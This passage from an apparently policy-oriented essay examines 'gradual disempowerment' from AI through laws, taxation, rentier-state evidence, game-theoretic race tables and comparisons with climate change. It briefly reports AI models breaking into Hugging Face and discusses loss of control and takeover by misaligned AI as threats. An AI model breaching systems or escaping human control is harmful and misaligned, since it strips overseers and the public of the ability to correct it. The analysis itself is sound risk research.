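| Loss of human judgement in decisions about people's lives | EU rules for high-risk uses, mostly from December 2027 | Few |

Some laws define risk in a way that leaves out gradual harm. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies can comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models by following a code of practice, which requires them to always examine four risks: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could weaken people's control over the state, but the other three are risks of sudden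 harm.

The economic proposals come closer. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft, would make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Governments would learn how quickly AI was replacing workers, but companies would not have to keep anyone employed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has proposed wage insurance, an expanded safety net and capital accounts. Wage insurance would replace part of a worker's lost pay, but it would not restore the bargaining power workers have when employers need them. Capital accounts might do more if they gave people a large enough share in the companies that benefit from AI.

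Measures to preserve people's influence over the state are rarer still. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024, requires countries that join it to protect democratic institutions. But it exempts national security and gives governments much freedom in how they apply it to private companies. In a non-binding appeal quoted by Hashim and colleagues, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

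The EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses may be the most relevant law so far. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and AI that assists judges. A person must be able to understand what such a system is doing and override it. But the rules apply to each system separately and don't require people to make any minimum number of decisions themselves, so an agency could comply by having one official oversee work that once took a hundred officials.

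## Whether the record predicts failure on structural AI risk

Few of the measures governments and companies have adopted so far deal with gradual disempowerment. It is too early to know whether they will do more in time, so writers on AI often look to climate change and other past dangers for guidance. The record is a good reason not to assume that people will act. But we can't use it to estimate how likely they are to fail, because six cases are too few and AI differs from all of them.

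### How people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, they need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police and army, which limits how badly they can treat the population as a whole. This need has always existed, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people.

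AI could weaken it roughly as follows:

1. A company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, and rivals that keep people in charge fall behind.
2. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike. They also have less to spend, so companies pay less attention to what they want.
3. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
4. The government gets more of its revenue from AI and less from workers, and begins to automate its own offices, police and army.
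5. People who want to reverse all this have fewer ways to do so.

This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, because each company and government only follows its own incentives. Kulveit and colleagues distinguished a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say, from one in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, mostly by taxing what people earn and spend. If it spends $10 billion on schools and clinics, workers become productive enough to bring in an extra $12 billion in tax. Then AI takes over most of the work, and the government replaces the lost revenue with a tax on AI profits.

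| Billions of dollars a year | Before AI does most of the work | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on people's earnings and spending | 80 | 10 |
| Tax on company profits | 20 | 90 |
| Effect on the budget of spending 10 on schools and clinics | +2 | −8.5 |
| Revenue lost if a general strike halves the tax from people | 40 | 5 |

The government is as rich as before, and its citizens can still vote. But even a government that cared only about money would once have paid for schools and clinics, and now it would close them. The government also has much less to fear from a strike.

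Existing taxes would speed up the change. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers pay payroll tax only on human staff, so a company that replaces them with AI also cuts its tax bill. These taxes generally pay for pensions and health care, so the money for supporting workers would shrink just as more of them needed it. A tax on AI profits would fill the gap, but Kulveit and colleagues warned that people who had lost their economic power would then depend on the state for their income, while the state depended less on them.

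Some governments may not be able to collect such a tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) contrasts the United States, where the owners of leading AI models are based, with Britain, where much of the profit would go to foreign owners as licence fees. British workers could lose their wages without their government gaining the revenue to replace that income.

The main evidence for this mechanism comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries with free health care for citizens. Their citizens do have little say in government, so these two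 countries look more like the milder outcome.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that export a lot of oil tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) tracked countries over time and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a state stops needing its citizens' taxes. But every oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, and AI might remove that need too.

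### Would everyone lose influence?

Critics accept much of this mechanism but expect a different result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that income that no longer goes to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are also people. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI raises output to 300 and owners receive all of it, total human income triples. But people who own no capital receive nothing unless the state taxes the owners.

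On this view, a small elite will probably end up holding extreme power. The critic guessed that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, was ten times more likely than everybody losing influence to AI that works as its makers intended. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and would have every reason to stop before they lost control themselves.

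David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied to a similar argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He pointed out that English aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. But he admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small share forever.

The critic seems to be right that not everyone would lose influence. For most citizens, though, it would hardly matter whether AI systems or a few dozen powerful people had stopped needing them. The state funded by AI taxes shows how power could become this concentrated without a coup. Structural AI risk includes that outcome, so the objection has more bearing on who would be left in control than on how much danger everyone else would face.

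A different objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, since well-designed systems might be less selfish and more competent than politicians. That is possible, but people would need some way to take the decisions back if the handover went badly. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, expresses great uncertainty about how likely any of these scenarios is.

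### The argument from past failures

The argument that the record should make us worry about structural AI risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments knew the stakes of climate change, antibiotic resistance and nuclear weapons, and their knowledge was not enough to produce adequate action.
2. Structural AI risk shares the features that made those problems hard.
3. People agree less about the stakes of AI than about the stakes of those problems.
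4. So nobody should assume that governments will take adequate action on structural AI risk.

The record rules out confidence that people will act on structural AI risk in time, but predicting that they will fail would require much more evidence.

The first premise is sound, mainly because of climate change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sums up that failure as "The issue isn't knowledge, it's action." Nuclear abolition is weaker support, since many officials in nuclear-armed states don't want it, but one clear failure is enough to show that knowledge doesn't guarantee action. Applying the premise to AI is harder, because no government has declared how much influence people should keep. Without such a target, a future failure might be hard to identify.

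The second premise fits gradual disempowerment better than it fits accidents. A company protects itself by containing its models properly, but if it keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply, it pays the whole cost while the benefit to democracy is spread over everyone. Countries are in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues warned that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. Limits therefore depend on international coordination. AI companies and their investors are also organized and rich, much like the owners of oil fields.

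A cheap substitute for unsafe AI would help, but it is hard to see what that would be. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever undercut unsafe AI on price the way solar power now undercuts coal. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests, governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's cost-sharing arrangements. But they would still lack the scientific consensus and the substitutes that the Protocol had.

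The third premise is also largely true. Chatonsky pointed out that scientists can track climate change with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, but cannot reliably verify whether a highly capable AI system shares people's aims. Gradual disempowerment is harder still to measure, and even people who worry about AI disagree about whether it is a separate problem.

The public may nevertheless find it easier to care about structural AI risk than about rogue AI. The essay *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that when Anthropic asked people what worried them about AI, 64 percent named job losses and 27 percent named AI that escapes control, the least common answer. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* reports that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Losing jobs is an early step in gradual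 disempowerment, so voters might oppose it without having heard of the theory. But they might also accept government payments in place of wages.

### What six cases can establish

Three successes in six cases give only a weak estimate of people's chance of dealing with AI. If every foreseen disaster has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in success, and we consider every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely before looking at any cases (a uniform prior), then after three successes and three failures the probability of each value is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*)³. The average is 0.5, but the middle 95 percent of the probability runs from about 0.18 to 0.82. The record is therefore compatible with people averting as few as about one foreseen disaster in five or as many as about four in five. Even 60 cases, half of them successes, would only narrow the range to between 0.38 and 0.62.

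The calculation also treats the six cases as a random sample, but writers discuss them because they are famous and illustrate a point. If people had averted 90 out of 100 foreseen disasters, anyone who picked three successes and three failures would still get a success rate of one half, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often people succeed.

It is hard to guess which way such lists are biased. People forget disasters that somebody prevented, or dismiss them as false alarms, as many did with the year 2000 bug, so failures are easier to find than successes. On the other hand, no list could include a disaster that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. The six cases also aren't independent, because many of the same governments dealt with several of them and negotiators learned from earlier treaties, so together they provide less information than six unrelated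 cases would.

People also disagree about what counts as a success. Someone impressed by the 83 percent fall in nuclear warheads could count that case as a success. Someone else could leave out the year 2000 bug, since each organisation could fix its own computers and hardly needed to cooperate.

| How to count the cases | Successes | 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes and three failures | 3 of 6 | 0.18–0.82 |
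| Nuclear arms cuts count as a success | 4 of 6 | 0.29–0.90 |
| Year 2000 bug left out | 2 of 5 | 0.12–0.78 |

Both changes are defensible, and each moves the interval by several points. A yes-or-no count also leaves out partial success, such as the degree of expected warming the world has avoided since 2015.

The average success rate would be a poor guide to AI even if we knew it exactly, because the obstacles differ from one problem to another. The comparison with climate change is more useful because it shows which obstacles are likely to recur with AI.

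### Why AI may be harder than climate change

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most shared problems become easier to solve as the damage grows. Fishing crews gain by overfishing at first, but they earn nothing once the fish are gone, and crews that meet every season can punish those who cheat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all human work, may not follow this pattern. The temptation to race for it might never fade, because using AGI doesn't exhaust it, the first country to build it might keep its lead for good, and rivals can't easily see how close the others are.

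The essay also gives a good reply, that a country that races may lose control of what it builds. Suppose sole possession of AGI is worth 10 to a country, losing the race is worth 0, and everyone loses 10 if AGI escapes control. If both countries hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| What the two countries do | Value to the first country if the chance of losing control is 10% | If it is 30% |
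|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 8 | 4 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −1 | −3 |
| Both race | 3.5 | 0.5 |

At a 10 percent risk the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but above 20 percent it becomes a coordination game. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore make an agreement much easier to reach. Such evidence would help less with gradual disempowerment, because a government might win the race, keep full control of its AI systems and still stop needing its citizens, and its leaders might not count that as a loss.

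The essay also compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can strike back after a nuclear attack, which deters attackers, but a country that loses a race to AGI might be unable to retaliate. Nuclear tests also shake the ground and leave traces in the air, whereas developers can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that most harms from AI grow a little with each improvement. The exception is the point at which people lose control of AI, and nobody knows where that is. In laboratory experiments, groups often failed to avoid a disaster when they didn't know how much they had to pay to prevent it. Gradual disempowerment may have no single point that people could try to stay below. An agency with 100 officials hardly changes when it replaces the first with AI, or the forty-first. But countries protected the ozone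 layer without knowing any threshold, so the lack of one doesn't settle whether people will fail to act on AI.

Duvenaud expects AI to make almost every good and service cheaper at first, perhaps for a long time, before people have to compete with machines for land or energy. Voters would therefore have to give up something they already enjoy to prevent a loss they haven't yet felt. Coal and oil also made billions of people richer and healthier, so *Notes from the other existential risk* exaggerates the contrast with climate change when it remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. The more important difference is that solar panels can now supply the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a country that limited AI might have to do without some of the medical discoveries AI would bring.

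Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, pictured AI as rising along an almost vertical curve, while society's capacity to absorb change rises on a gentle slope beneath it. Governments needed 21 years of annual climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, according to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*. If AI talks that began at the 2023 Bletchley summit took as long, they would reach an agreement in 2044.

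AI's speed has one advantage, however. Climate policy is difficult in large part because voters pay now for benefits that arrive after they die. If AI transforms the economy within ten or twenty years, most of today's voters and politicians will live with the results of their own decisions.

Gradual disempowerment differs most from the other cases because it would weaken the tools people need to stop it, whereas a hotter climate doesn't prevent anyone from voting for a carbon tax. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that replaced them might not, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they began. Duvenaud fears that governments would restrict protest because millions of unemployed people would have time for it.

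*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, because they will understand it better once it begins, can use AI to help, and will have an enormous incentive to act if everybody is losing out. This is persuasive about the early stages, while most people still have jobs and votes that count. Later, people would have less power to act, even though they would have more reason to. The climate record is also discouraging, because governments had decades to respond to gradual warming and let much of that time pass.

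### Why AI may be easier

The most common argument for optimism is that very few organisations build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI developers and "a dozen or two states that matter". The supply of hardware is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could in principle limit AI development by regulating a few factories, whereas carbon dioxide comes from too many sources to be controlled this way.

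This advantage may not last. The IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) expected a few large firms to gradually give way to many smaller players. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists more diverse actors among the reasons AI is harder to govern than climate change. The disagreement depends partly on which actors one counts. A few companies train the leading models, but gradual disempowerment would result from the choices of millions of employers, officials and consumers who use them. Limits on a few developers could slow that process by holding back what AI can do, but employers and officials would still decide whether to replace workers and judges with it. Even a small group of rivals can fail to cooperate, as the nuclear case shows.

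AI also causes incidents that people can see. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the heads of rival companies soon called for a slowdown, whereas no single flood has had such an effect on oil companies. But *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against expecting too much from a crisis, since neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistani floods of 2022 led to action on the scale of the problem. It draws on the philosopher Roman Krznaric to argue that rapid change also needs a strong movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. Gradual disempowerment is less likely than rogue AI to cause such a crisis, because people would not lose their influence on any particular day. Mass layoffs might come closest to a visible incident.

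Governments want to stay in power, which should make them wary of AI they might not be able to control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to imagine Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies all letting themselves lose power. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI might help them verify an agreement. This is a strong argument that humans won't lose control to AI altogether. It is much less reassuring for ordinary citizens, because a ruler who fears an uprising may welcome AI police that never disobey. The wish for control can also make governments race to develop AI. The IMF noted that the United States and China each aim to achieve supremacy in AI and deny it to the other.

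Finally, reducing AI risk requires countries to replace less old equipment than slowing climate change does. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's machinery at a cost of many trillions of dollars, and calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial by comparison. It adds that many AI developers admit the danger, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history.

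The argument about cost works well for testing and containing models, but protecting people's influence could mean giving up much of the growth that AI makes possible. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value is lost to a limit, the harder companies will try to get around it. Still, most offices and government agencies have not yet reorganized around AI, so rules adopted now would threaten fewer established businesses than a ban on coal does, though this advantage shrinks every year.

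These comparisons make AI accidents look somewhat easier to prevent than climate change, and gradual disempowerment look harder. Few developers, visible incidents and low costs mainly help with preventing accidents. AI's early benefits and the erosion of people's power to respond mainly make gradual disempowerment harder to prevent.

### Did people lack control or fail to use it?

The ten countries in the earlier example could each have gained $5 billion by acting together, which is why their ability to do so counted as latent control. But one could also say that the group never had this ability, because the countries had no way to bind one another. Likewise, every large emitter could have cut its emissions faster, but it doesn't follow that humanity, as things stood, could have made all of them do so.

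The essay *The Choice Transition* treats people's control over history as a matter of degree. People have some foresight, some preferences about the distant future and some ability to coordinate, but too little of each to choose humanity's overall direction. They have eradicated smallpox, but the modern world is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave their great-great-grandchildren.

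Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers a worse possibility, an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

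Assadi named three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a community could safely ignore its competitors. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no effective world government will form, a 60 percent chance that states won't coordinate strongly without one, and a 50 percent chance that defence won't be strong enough if both are missing. The chance of having none of the three is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 percent. If competition always decides the outcome in that case, the risk is at least 27 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but anyone who dismisses the risk has to be very confident that at least one of the three will come about.

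The history of farming is weak evidence of what people can do today, as Assadi acknowledged, because nobody in the Stone Age could have organized a worldwide agreement. The modern cases are better evidence, and they suggest that people often have control they are not using. China and India could have given up CFCs before the Montreal Protocol, but they joined it after members offered money and threatened their trade. English hospitals could have reduced MRSA infections before the government told them to. In both cases, people acted because their incentives changed. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* added that people sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

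Climate change is harder to classify. Governments have some control, since they have shown that they can make clean power cheap and pass laws that cut emissions. But nobody has yet found a way to make all the large emitters act fast enough, and without an institution that can do this, that control is of little practical use.

If people mostly have control and fail to use it, gradual disempowerment matters because it could take away their chance to act late. Acting late has often done a lot of good. The European Union issued too many permits when it opened its carbon market in 2005, and the price collapsed. Regulators later tightened the limit, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent, according to the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). If people have a 20 percent chance of dealing with a problem in any given decade,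 they have a 67 percent chance of doing so within five decades, but only a 36 percent chance if they lose the ability to act after two. On this reading, the most urgent task is to protect the means of changing course, such as fair elections, the right to strike and officials who understand the systems they oversee.

If people never had much collective control, they have less of it to lose, but they would lose the protection they get from being needed. That protection has kept governments and companies fairly responsive even when nobody was in control. This could be the more dangerous situation, because people would have nothing to fall back on once their work and taxes no longer mattered. A treaty to limit AI would also be a poor remedy, since it would require the coordination that people lack. It might make more sense to give people something that doesn't depend on their labour, such as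 shares in the companies that own AI, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

AI could also change how much control people have. *The Choice Transition* suggests that it might help them predict the results of their decisions and make agreements they can't make now. But it might also leave them fewer choices. A company today can spend money on what its owners and employees value and still survive, partly because its rivals can't expand quickly. Companies run by AI might be able to, and could drive out any competitor that pursued more than efficiency.
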